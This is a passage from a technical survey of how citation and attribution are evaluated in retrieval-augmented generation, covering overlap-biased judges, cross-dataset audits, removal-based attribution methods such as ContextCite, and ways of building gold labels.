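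PAWS is one of the six collections used to train TRUE, ALCE's judge, so we can't assume that TRUE fails as often as the 2019 models did. But training on reordered words may not help with other kinds of misleading overlap, such as a sentence that leaves out a qualification.

### Metrics that followed density

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared FactCC and DAE, two entailment-based metrics in use for checking summaries, with human ratings of summaries from 16 systems on CNN/DailyMail. Both metrics correlated more strongly with density, the average length of the copied fragments, than with the human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings, and DAE's was 0.76 and 0.38. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

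Some correlation with density is to be expected, because copied summaries really are more often faithful. The useful question is how much a metric adds once density is known. The partial correlation gives an estimate:

r = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √( (1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²) )

Here r₁ is the metric's correlation with human ratings, r₂ is its correlation with density, and r₃ is the correlation between density and human ratings. If r₃ is also 0.38, DAE's partial correlation with human ratings, controlling for density, is only about 0.15.

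This affects how the metrics rank systems. Durmus and colleagues counted how often each metric agreed with people about which of two systems was more faithful. They then repeated the count for systems with human ratings above 4.5 out of 5 and density below 30.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems with lower density |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
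| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Both learned metrics did worse than chance in the second group. The differences in faithfulness are smaller there, which makes ranking harder for any metric, but the metric in the last row did better. For that metric, the researchers trained a model to judge faithfulness and penalised it when a second component could predict density from its internal representations.

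The less extractive systems were not very abstractive by the standards of RAG answers. Their cut-off, a density of 30, is about eleven times the density of the typical Llama-3-8B answer that Long and colleagues measured.

### Judges based on general language models

Many evaluators now prompt a general language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. Early versions made different mistakes from TRUE. Yifei Li and colleagues built AttributionBench from seven collections of human-labelled claims, including SALAD, HAGRID and the search-engine answers of 2023. It has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so doubling the published shares of false positives and false negatives gives the error rate in each class.

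| Judge | Answers | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | Search engines, 2023 | 31% | 32% |
| TRUE | SALAD | 36% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | Search engines, 2023 | 7% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | SALAD | 8% | 46% |

GPT-4, without step-by-step reasoning, accepted about half or more of the unsupported claims in both sets. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did better, with an average macro-F1 score of around 80% across the benchmark. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed 66% of them to missed details or missing inferences. In one such error, the evidence described a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted the claim that this person became a traitor. Another 27% came from differences in what the model and the annotators could see, so some of the labels are doubtful.

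A judge that accepts any claim on the right subject would make such errors, but they don't show that shared words caused the mistake. The claim about the traitor shares few words with its evidence. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested the role of surface features more directly. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels for summaries from features like word overlap. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. Five specialised metrics and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, all did worse on the hard summaries.

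In a second test, they added a random sentence from the source to a summary that contained an error. Most metrics gave the padded summary a higher score, and the increase was often as large as the one from correcting the error. GPT-4o-mini was largely unaffected. Its main weakness was relying on its own knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the model rated the unsupported but true summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake when the source was accurate.

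Evidence from 2026 is thinner. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a language-model judge with people rating interpretations of what speakers had said. Where they disagreed most about faithfulness, the judge tended to mark down inferences that people accepted, often because the information was "not explicitly stated". It also gave top marks to some responses that closely mirrored the topic of the original but that people found thin or unsupported. Both patterns resemble the older fault of judging support by closeness to the source. But the cases were selected for large disagreements, and interpreting a remark allows much more latitude than supporting a factual sentence.

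Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "overlap bias" in a different sense in *Blind to the Human Touch*. All but one of their nine small judges increasingly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones as the two shared fewer words. The study compares summaries with each other, so it does not show whether judges mistake shared words for support from a source.

None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would give the judge four versions of each fact: copied and supported, reworded and supported, worded like the source but unsupported, and worded differently and unsupported. Some of the tricks that worked on older metrics fail on newer judges, but it is unclear how much these judges still depend on wording.

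### An audit across datasets

A judge that agrees well with people on one dataset may do badly on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 labelled examples from four of AttributionBench's sources and, separately, on 2,150 from HAGRID. The scorers ranged from a plain count of shared words to entailment models and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, as a prompted judge on a smaller sample.

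The measure is AUROC, the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the eight scorers and Opus.

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model trained on MNLI | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
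| SALAD | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Search engines, 2023 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA, specialist questions | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | not tested |

A scorer passed the audit if it stayed within the margin of error of the best scorer on all four AttributionBench sources. None of the eight scorers passed. The MNLI model was the best on AttributedQA but close to chance on SALAD. Between those two datasets, 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers changed order.

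Choosing a scorer by its results on other datasets also failed. Tianyu Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth. It fell short of the best scorer for that dataset by 0.21 on AttributedQA, 0.38 on SALAD, and about 0.05 on each of the other two, an average of 0.17. Always using MiniCheck would have reduced the average shortfall to 0.04, but nobody could have known this without the labels from all four datasets.

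The column for shared words is the most relevant to copying. On SALAD and the search-engine answers, counting shared words separates supported from unsupported sentences fairly well, and BERTScore, which matches individual words by similarity, is the best of the eight. A judge could do well on such data by following overlap alone. This may be especially true of SALAD because some of its answers came from models that had no documents, so their sentences would tend to be both unsupported and worded differently from the documents.

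But wording doesn't fully explain the changes in ranking. Ding and colleagues found that a measure of rewording for each example did not clearly separate the cases where BERTScore and the MNLI model did well. Evidence length is another possible explanation. It averaged 103 words on AttributedQA and 321 on SALAD, and the MNLI model did well on HAGRID, where the evidence is short. However, that model's results differed between datasets even when their evidence was similar in length, so the cause remains unknown.

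In a separate test, the researchers paired each answer sentence with its own passages and the five passages from other questions that shared the most words with it. Word counting ranked a passage from another question first for 22.5% of sentences, and a model comparing meanings did so for 6.6%. An entailment model did so for 41.5% of a smaller sample, possibly because many of the sentences combine several passages, so no single passage entails them.

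Claude Opus 4.8 was the most consistent judge and never scored close to chance. However, it was not always the best, cost about 100 times as much, and returned no usable score for 15% of its examples. On the search-engine answers, it did no better than counting shared words, although the samples differ too much for a strict comparison.

Agreement between models also could not replace human labels. When Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 examples, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels.

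### The copy ceiling

A benchmark can also show in advance how much of its score is available by copying. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, does this for a system that looks up concepts in a structured collection of texts and adds what it finds to a model's prompt. The questions ask for names, and recall is the share of the correct names that appear in the answer. The control asks how a word-for-word copy of the supplied text would score:

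copy ceiling = correct names that appear in the supplied text / all correct names

gain over copy = recall of the model's answer − copy ceiling

Across ten models and 510 questions, average recall was 0.265 without the supplied text and about 0.92 with it. Every model scored 0.022 to 0.067 below the copy ceiling of 0.964, so all the gain in recall could have come from repeating names already in the prompt. Models produced a correct name that was not in the text only three times in 11,360 observations.

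The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model that remembers a missing name can score above it. A score below the ceiling also doesn't prove that the model only copied. In O'Hare's example, the question is which component Project A needs. According to the supplied text, the project relies on Module B, which needs Component C. A model produces "Component C" whether it follows both steps or copies the whole text.

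The control also depends on the search step. When O'Hare reworded the questions to avoid the collection's vocabulary, the share of correct names in the supplied text fell from 0.964 to 0.328. The result does not measure usefulness. In a separate study of 114 questions, a model acting as judge rated the system's answers 0.27 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the system had the supplied text. O'Hare tested only this system, on a collection written almost entirely by language models, and took the correct names from that same collection, which makes a high ceiling likely.

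O'Hare notes that ALCE treats the copied passage as a shortcut to rule out, while this control uses it as a reference point. In ALCE, the five passages that GPT-3.5 received for each ASQA question contain 56.8% of the correct short answers, so copying all five would score 56.8 on correctness. GPT-3.5 scored 40.4, so the same subtraction gives a gain over copy of −16.4 points. Its answers were still far more useful than 500 words of raw text, but neither correctness nor citation recall measures that difference.

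### When a high score for copying is right

Defenders of these scores can fairly reply that a copied sentence is usually supported. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the quoted answers had almost no wrong citations. If a product mostly quotes its sources, a citation recall near 100% may describe it accurately, and its readers benefit from that support. A judge that marked such answers down for copying would measure support incorrectly.

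The difficulty comes when evaluators compare systems that word their answers differently. Let t be the true share of supported sentences, h the share of supported sentences that the judge accepts, and f the share of unsupported sentences that it accepts. Then

measured recall = t × h + (1 − t) × f

Suppose two systems each have 90% of their sentences supported, and the judge accepts 2% of unsupported sentences. If one system copies, h, the share of supported sentences the judge accepts, is about 0.99, as in ALCE's shortcut test, and measured recall is 0.89. If the other rewords, h might be 0.64, the rate at which TRUE accepted supported claims on SALAD, and measured recall would be 0.58. The judge's errors alone would create a 31-point gap between two equally reliable systems. The real gap could be smaller or larger, because SALAD mixes copied and reworded sentences and nobody has reported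 TRUE's error rates for each kind.

A lenient judge would distort the comparison in the other direction by accepting reworded sentences that go beyond their sources. In either case, a high score on copied answers is poor evidence of how well a system cites, or a judge decides, when the answer must be worked out from the source, such as George Harrison's age from a source that gives only two dates.

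## Removing source text to see what the answer depended on

String searches and comparisons of meaning look for resemblance between an answer and its sources. To test whether the answer depended on a particular passage, researchers can delete that passage from the prompt and measure how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. If the probability falls sharply, the answer depended on the passage, whether the model copied it, reworded it or combined it with something else. The test needs no shared words or gold labels. It measures contributive attribution, which means it identifies passages that influenced the answer, whether or not they support it.

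### An example with three passages

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This number is usually tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) scores each document by the drop in this sum after its removal, divided by the number of tokens n in the answer:

effect of d = [ log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except d) ] / n

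The answer stays the same, so the model only has to score it again, which is much faster than writing a new one. The remaining passages keep their original labels. Otherwise, deleting passage 1 could renumber passage 2 as passage 1, and a citation like "[2]" would become unlikely for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Suppose a model has three passages about George Harrison. Passage A gives his date of birth, B gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, and C describes his guitar playing. The model answers, in ten tokens, that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The log-probabilities in the table are invented and use natural logarithms.

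| Passages in the prompt | log P(answer) | Drop | Drop per token | How many times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −2.0 | – | – | – |
| B and C | −5.2 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 24.5 |
| A and C | −4.1 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 8.2 |
| A and B | −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

Removing either date makes the answer much less likely, so the test finds both passages. A search for "25" would find only the birthday in passage A.

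Some methods turn the drops into shares of the total, here 59%, 39% and 2%. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) does this to tell whether a fact came from the prompt or the model already knew it. With k passages, it counts a passage as used if its share is at least 1/k, which is 33% in this example. But shares don't show how large the drops are. If the model remembered Harrison's age, the drops might be only 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Passage A would still have a 60% share and count as used, although removing it lowers the probability of the answer by only 6%. Whenever any drop is positive, this rule marks at least one passage as used, because the largest of k shares can't be smaller than 1/k.

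### How ContextCite works

Removing passages one at a time takes a separate run for each, and it can miss passages that matter only in combination. ContextCite, the 2024 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random combinations:

1. A program splits the documents into sources, usually single sentences.
2. It makes at least 32 versions of the documents, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability.
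3. For each version, the model computes the probability p of its original answer. The program converts this to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
4. The program fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present.
5. The weight of each sentence in this linear model is its attribution score.

The linear model has the form

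predicted log-odds = b + Σ wᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, wᵢ is the weight of the sentence, and b is a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to Σ |wᵢ|. The penalty makes the model sparse, which means that most weights are exactly zero. Sparsity suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it greatly reduces the number of versions needed. In one example, Llama-3-8B had 98 sentences about the climate of Antarctica, and 32 versions were enough to single out two of them, with weights of 58.1 and 33.9. The next highest weight was 3.06.

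Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with two measures. One is the drop in log-probability after removing the k sentences with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log P(answer | all sentences) − log P(answer | all but the top k)

A larger drop means that the method found sentences that mattered more. The other measure tests the scores on new random removals. For each removal, the evaluator predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain. The measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, which is 1 if the scores put all the removals in the right order.

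On both measures, ContextCite with 32 versions matched or beat four simpler methods: removing one sentence at a time, averaging attention weights, using gradients, and comparing embeddings. The evaluation favours ContextCite because both measures define importance as the effect of removal, which is what ContextCite estimates. Neither measure tests whether a reader would accept the chosen sentences as evidence.

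Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of the text that remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Summaries and short answers

Cohen-Wang and colleagues published the correlation between predicted and actual effects for 16 random examples from each of three datasets, using 256 removals per example. The table gives medians calculated from those values.

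| Dataset | Task | Average number of source sentences | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Summarise a news article | 32 | 0.95 | 0.75–0.99 |
| TyDi QA | Answer a question from a Wikipedia article | 166 | 0.90 | 0.77–0.99 |
| Natural Questions | Answer a Google search from a Wikipedia article | 103 | 0.81 | 0.37–0.96 |

The predictions were most accurate for summaries, which a string search would probably handle less well than short answers. This is partly because removing text affects a summary much more. The log-odds of each summary varied by 100 or more across the removals. In the Natural Questions example with a correlation of 0.37, the answer's log-odds varied by only about 3, which left little variation for the linear model to predict.

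Summaries also draw on more of the source. A source sentence counts as relevant here if removing it changes the probability by at least a factor of two. By that measure, 95% of summary sentences had at most 11 relevant source sentences, compared with six for Natural Questions.

The weights differ greatly in scale between two examples. In one, a summary sentence reports that police arrested a director of a gambling firm and six other people in a £21 million fraud inquiry. The four highest weights, between 10.8 and 34.3, belong to source sentences that each contain part of this information. In the other, the model answers that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest weight is 0.04, although the article's opening sentence names the party. The model may have already known the answer or been able to infer it from other sentences about Askin and the Liberals,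 and the weights don't distinguish between these explanations.

These results are encouraging for reworded text, but they don't isolate the effect of rewording. CNN/DailyMail summaries tend to stay close to the article, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't report how many words the answers shared with their sources. Sorting the same answers by coverage would be a better test.

### Cheaper estimates

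With 32 removals, ContextCite costs about 32 times as much as writing the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced this cost by predicting the effects of removal from the model's attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head h a coefficient θ_h, because some heads are much better guides than others:

score of a source = Σ θ_h × (attention that head h gives to the source while the model writes the answer)

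The researchers fit the coefficients once for each model, using 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. Including training, AT2 takes less total time than ContextCite with 32 runs per answer after about 2,000 answers.

AT2 predicted the effects of removing source text about as well as methods that perform many removals for each answer. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which a plain average of attention weights worked poorly. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. The main results are averaged over both summaries and answers to questions, so we can't tell from them whether AT2 works equally well for both.

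MIRAGE, from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, removes all the documents at once to find the words in an answer that depend on them. At each token, it compares the model's predictions with and without the documents:

change = Σ P_with(t) × log( P_with(t) / P_without(t) )

The sum is over every token t that the model could write next. For answer tokens with a large change, MIRAGE then uses gradients to find the document tokens that influenced them most.

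Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE separately on short and long answers. For short answers in five languages, it agreed with human labels in 83.4% of cases without any tuning on labelled examples. The entailment model TRUE agreed in 84.2% of cases with English translations and 68.0% without them. For long answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, TRUE judged the citations. MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6 for answers from Zephyr, a small open model, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations. For Llama 2, the scores were closer, at 27.6 and 26.0. The scores for short and long answers aren't comparable, because people judged the short answers and a model judged the long ones. In both tests, the labels record whether a document supports an answer, while MIRAGE is designed to find documents that influenced it.

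TRUE and MIRAGE disagreed about one of Zephyr's answers. Zephyr wrote that entering a code prevents false alarms, but the document says the code stops the siren after someone sets off an alarm by accident. TRUE accepted the document as support, probably because the wording is so similar, while MIRAGE found no document that had influenced the sentence.

### Facts that appear more than once

Removal tests work poorly when several sources contain the same information. If two passages both give Harrison's date of birth, the model can use either, so deleting one hardly changes the probability of the answer. A method that removes one passage at a time would give both a score near zero.

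Random removals handle this better, because they sometimes delete both copies. Suppose the log-odds of an answer rise by L when at least one of m copies of a fact is present. If ContextCite keeps each copy half the time, the weight of a copy is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. Ignoring the LASSO penalty, this gives

weight of each copy = L − L × (1 − 1 / 2^(m − 1)) = L / 2^(m − 1)

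ContextCite assigns each copy of a fact half the full effect when there are two copies and a quarter when there are three. It can still find a repeated fact, but it may rank less important sentences above it.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in long documents with text, tables and charts. One question was about the highest percentage of voters who noticed more mudslinging than usual in an election campaign. The benchmark's gold label is a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text on that page and twice on page 34. The researchers covered the labelled region with a grey box and checked whether models that had answered correctly could still do so. The table shows the share of correct answers that remained correct.

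| Model | Fact with copies: labelled region masked | Fact with copies: all known copies masked | Fact without known copies: labelled region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave 25 of its 29 correct answers when the labelled region was masked but the fact had a copy elsewhere. Masking only that region would have wrongly suggested that most of these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, but the pattern is the same for all four models. Some answers stayed correct even when every known copy was masked, partly because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

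Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. When a copy was present, the labelled passage received about a third of its usual score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as that of a single passage with no copy, so ContextCite had divided the credit among them.

The experiment always included a copy in the prompt, so it doesn't show how common copies are. In a separate count, 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark had an exact equivalent of a required fact outside the gold label. The figure was 28% in another benchmark, where a search step had already chosen the candidate passages. RAG prompts probably contain many duplicates for the same reason, since a search for one fact tends to return several passages that state it.

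Duplicates can also distort benchmarks whose gold labels come from removing text. *DocAttriBench* uses masking to find the part of a page that an answer depends on, and it filters out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues found that, among the questions they could check, it had kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies.

To remove every copy of a fact, an evaluator first has to find them all. Many are reworded, such as a sentence that restates a value from a chart. Searching for key strings found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages it returned contained one. When a model checked each candidate, precision rose to 50% but recall fell to 47%. Removal is meant to avoid having to match reworded text, but finding duplicates requires it. Even removing every copy shows only that the answer depended on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it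 can't show which copy the model read.

### Correct citations to unused documents

A model can answer from a memorized fact just as it can from another copy of the source text, but an evaluator can't delete the memorized fact. If a model has memorized that Berlin is Germany's capital, removing a document about Berlin will hardly change its answer to a question about the capital, even if the model cites that document correctly.

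The best-known evidence of unfaithful citations is the experiment in which Command-R+ cited documents with planted words. According to the abstract of the conference version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure refers to 273 of 476 planted documents in one part of the experiment, not to the model's ordinary citations.

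Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents could have supplied the answers. The model repeated its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases when given only a planted document, compared with at least 30% when given documents it had originally cited. The difference suggests that most planted documents didn't contain the necessary information. But the model usually didn't repeat the statement even with the originally cited documents, which shows that a test can be unstable when it requires the model to write a new answer. Measuring the probability of a fixed answer avoids this problem.

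Removal is still a poor detector of unused citations. *Cited but Unused* (2026) uses AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well several methods tell used from unused sources. Removing one passage scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Removing all the documents scored 0.62 to 0.75, perhaps because this also deletes any duplicates. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51, which is indistinguishable from chance. According to the paper, a model can often recover the same fact from another source or from memory, so removing a source has little effect even when the model used it.

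A small drop after a passage is removed doesn't prove that the model ignored it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt. When either could have supplied the answer, the classifiers attributed it to the prompt in 87% of cases. If the classifiers were right, models often take facts from the prompt that they also remember, and a removal test wouldn't detect this. But the classifiers did worse when an unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words, so they may have relied partly on matching words.

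### Training models to report what they used

Outsiders often can't run these tests on commercial models. As *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains, models available only through a developer interface typically don't provide access to the probabilities the tests need. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test that needs only the model's answers.

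Researchers gave a model a question with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. They then removed the information and asked the question four more times. The information counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in the four tries without it. It counted as non-influential if the model didn't give that answer with it, or gave the answer at least three times without it. The researchers left out the remaining cases, in which the model gave the suggested answer with the information and exactly twice without it.

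The model also had to end each answer by naming the information it had relied on, or writing "none". Zhou and colleagues scored these statements by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential items named + share of non-influential items not named)

A model that always names the information, or never does, scores 0.5. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of those that had no influence, so it scored only about 0.53.

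Zhou and colleagues then developed CREDIT, a method that trains a model on its own answers after correcting only the final statement to match the result of the removal test. Across four open models, balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. One of them, Qwen3-8B, stayed at 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the corrected statements among the examples. The improvement therefore came from the removal test results, not from practice in writing such statements.

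The most relevant result for RAG comes from FaithEval, whose passages support false answers. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy there from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, mainly because the model stopped crediting passages that hadn't changed its answer. Training has to cover several kinds of information, though. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score on the output of software tools from 0.72 to 0.53.

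CREDIT also inherits the problem of duplicates. If two passages state the same answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the labelling rule would mark both as non-influential and the model would learn to write "none". Zhou and colleagues tested pairs of sources that contradicted each other, but not pairs that agreed. Their main tests used questions with one short answer. A summary that combines several passages would be harder to label, because no single passage supports the whole answer.

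### From influence to support

Even a perfect removal test can return a passage that contradicts the answer. In the Antarctica example, Llama-3-8B wrote that January temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26°C to −3°C. A sentence in the source gives −26°C as the average for August and −3°C as the average for January, so the answer is wrong. ContextCite correctly gave that sentence one of the two highest weights, because the model took the numbers from it.

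Answers that reach a conclusion in steps cause a different problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. ContextCite would probably find the source of the birth year but might find none for the age, because the model can work that out from its own previous sentence. The same could happen if an answer about Harrison gave both dates before his age. An evaluator could trace the age to the earlier sentences and then trace those to the documents. AT2 can already do something similar with reasoning models, by tracing a final answer to the reasoning the model wrote before it.

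Researchers can also combine removal with a check that the source supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to select the most influential sentences, then asked Llama-3-8B whether its answer followed from them. The model was up to 5% better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones than when it was given all the source text. The gain is modest, but combining the two steps makes sense. Removal can find the source of a reworded or combined answer without comparing words, as long as the fact appears only once and the model hasn't already learned it in training. A person or another model still has to decide whether the answer follows from that source.

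## Where correct labels for reworded answers can come from

When an answer is copied, the passage it came from is the gold label. QuoteSum's web tool, for example, recorded the source of each copied span. A reworded answer comes with no such record, so test builders need another way to identify the correct passage.

### People who match answers to sources

The most direct way to get correct labels is to ask people for them. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, built SPARK, a collection in which annotators matched professionally written news summaries to the articles behind them. They went through each summary one event at a time and marked the shortest stretches of text that fully covered the event. Five people qualified as annotators after several rounds of training, and each topic went to one of them. They made 2,256 matches for 1,332 facts,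 from 100 sets of about three articles each.

All five also annotated the same 31 summary sentences. For every pair of annotators, Ernst and colleagues divided the number of content words that both had marked by the number that either had marked. The average of this ratio, J, was 0.717. The F1 score of one annotator against another follows from it:

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

This gives about 0.84. A method as good as a trained person would score around that level, so differences above it mean little.

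SPARK's labels are corroborative, meaning that they mark spans that contain a fact, whether or not the summary's writer had read them. The summaries also reuse much of their sources' wording. On average, 52% of the words in a summary fact and 23% of its three-word sequences also occur in its closest source span. Ernst and colleagues conclude that the writers mostly copied from a single span. SPARK therefore tests the tracing of reworded text only if evaluators separate out the facts with little overlap.

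Software is a poor substitute for the annotators. Ernst and colleagues used a matching model, SuperPAL, to produce 1.5 million more matches as training data. SuperPAL's F1 against the human labels was 0.36 when finding the evidence for SPARK's facts.

A compromise is to let software propose sources and have people correct them. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran three search methods for each sentence and kept the candidates that at least two of them found. GPT-4o chose among these and labeled each source's relation to the sentence as quotation, compression (which includes paraphrase), inference, or something else, such as contradiction. Eight graduate students then checked its choices against the documents and added missing sources. They spent about 510 hours on 5,199 sentences, or about six minutes each. Zhu and colleagues report a cost of $0.20 per sentence, which is about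 $2 an hour, so the same work would cost far more in many places.

The students agreed more on where a sentence came from than on how the writer had changed the source. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 to 0.74 on the source sentences and 0.49 to 0.62 on the type of change, depending on the language and the number of documents. GPT-4o also had trouble identifying the type of change. With search results to choose from, it recognised 299 of 672 inferences and mislabelled another 311 as compression.

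The search step may also have biased the labels towards shared wording. Two of the three search methods match words, so any candidate that two methods found must have matched on words in at least one of them. A source sentence with entirely different wording could be included only if a student noticed it. TROVE's labels may therefore be least complete for the most heavily reworded sentences.

### Evidence chosen before the text

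A builder can avoid the search by choosing the evidence first and having a model write from it. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, SynQA. A program picks sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes following a link from one article to another. It gives only these sentences to Llama 70B, which writes a question and answer that should require them. For example, one sentence might name the architect of a bridge, a linked article might give the architect's birthplace, and the question might ask where the bridge's architect was born. The program then restores the full articles and adds up to three similar ones as distractors. The researchers produced about a million examples this way without human labelling, and used them to train attribution models, not to test them.

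Llama 70B had no other text to draw on, but it may have memorized the articles during training. It could also have written a question that needs only one of two chosen sentences, and then the label includes one sentence too many. Restoring the articles may also bring back another sentence that states the same fact. Radevski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the added articles and consider it rare.

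They also tried the opposite order, having several models vote on the supporting sentences for existing questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA. A small Llama model trained on those labels had an F1 of 54 to 56 on HotpotQA, compared with 78 after training on SynQA. This favours choosing the evidence first, especially since the lower-scoring model had trained on HotpotQA questions. But the scores are indirect evidence about the labels, because a model can learn from data that contain many mistakes, and HotpotQA's answers are short and mostly copied.

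Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, use the same order to write summaries and long answers. A model selects spans from the documents, groups them, and writes one sentence per group, and the selected spans serve as the citation. But here the model sees the spans highlighted inside the surrounding documents, which helps it work out whom a pronoun refers to but also lets it use facts from outside the spans.

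The chosen spans often seem to support the sentences. When Slobodkin and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini through the three steps, the entailment model TRUE found that the spans supported 79.5% of summary sentences and 78.7% of sentences in long answers. For a smaller model that they trained for each step, the figures were 64.4% and 52.7%. TRUE's own errors account for some of the failures, but a small human check in *LAQuer* found that the chosen spans supported only 54% of the facts rewritten to stand alone. The researchers suspect that the spans often lack the context that identifies the people or events in a sentence. Labels made this way would be incomplete for almost half of the facts, though sometimes only a name would be missing.

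The same leak occurs with document images. A model generated the Paper-VISA dataset by looking at whole pages, each with one part outlined in red, and writing a question and answer about that part. *DocAttriBench* reports that, of 100 examples inspected, 23 had a question and answer that did not match the outlined part, and 10 had answers with invented or incorrect details. Four questions mentioned the red box, which a model taking the test would not see.

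Showing the model only the evidence, as in SynQA, is therefore safer, provided that pronouns in the evidence are first replaced with names. The labels then come close to contributive attribution for the model that wrote the answer. They would be fully contributive only if a removal test confirmed that every chosen sentence affected the answer.

### Copied answers that a model rewords

*DocAttriBench* takes its questions about document pages from eight existing collections. The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rewords the answers and then reads each page with one part masked at a time, while a program records how far the answer's average log-probability per token falls. The part whose masking causes the largest drop becomes the gold label. The program discards the example if that drop is below 0.1 or if the second-largest drop is within 0.1 of it. For a ten-token answer, a drop of 0.1 per token makes the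 whole answer about 2.7 times less likely.

This method is practical for labeling 295,554 questions, but both steps make mistakes. In a check of 200 reworded answers, 4.5% contained invented content. Most of it was small changes to names and titles, which are often the best clues to a source.

Three people checked the labels by marking the correct parts of the page for 100 examples per source. Before filtering, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of answer. The table shows accuracy after filtering, where any example with invented content counts as wrong.

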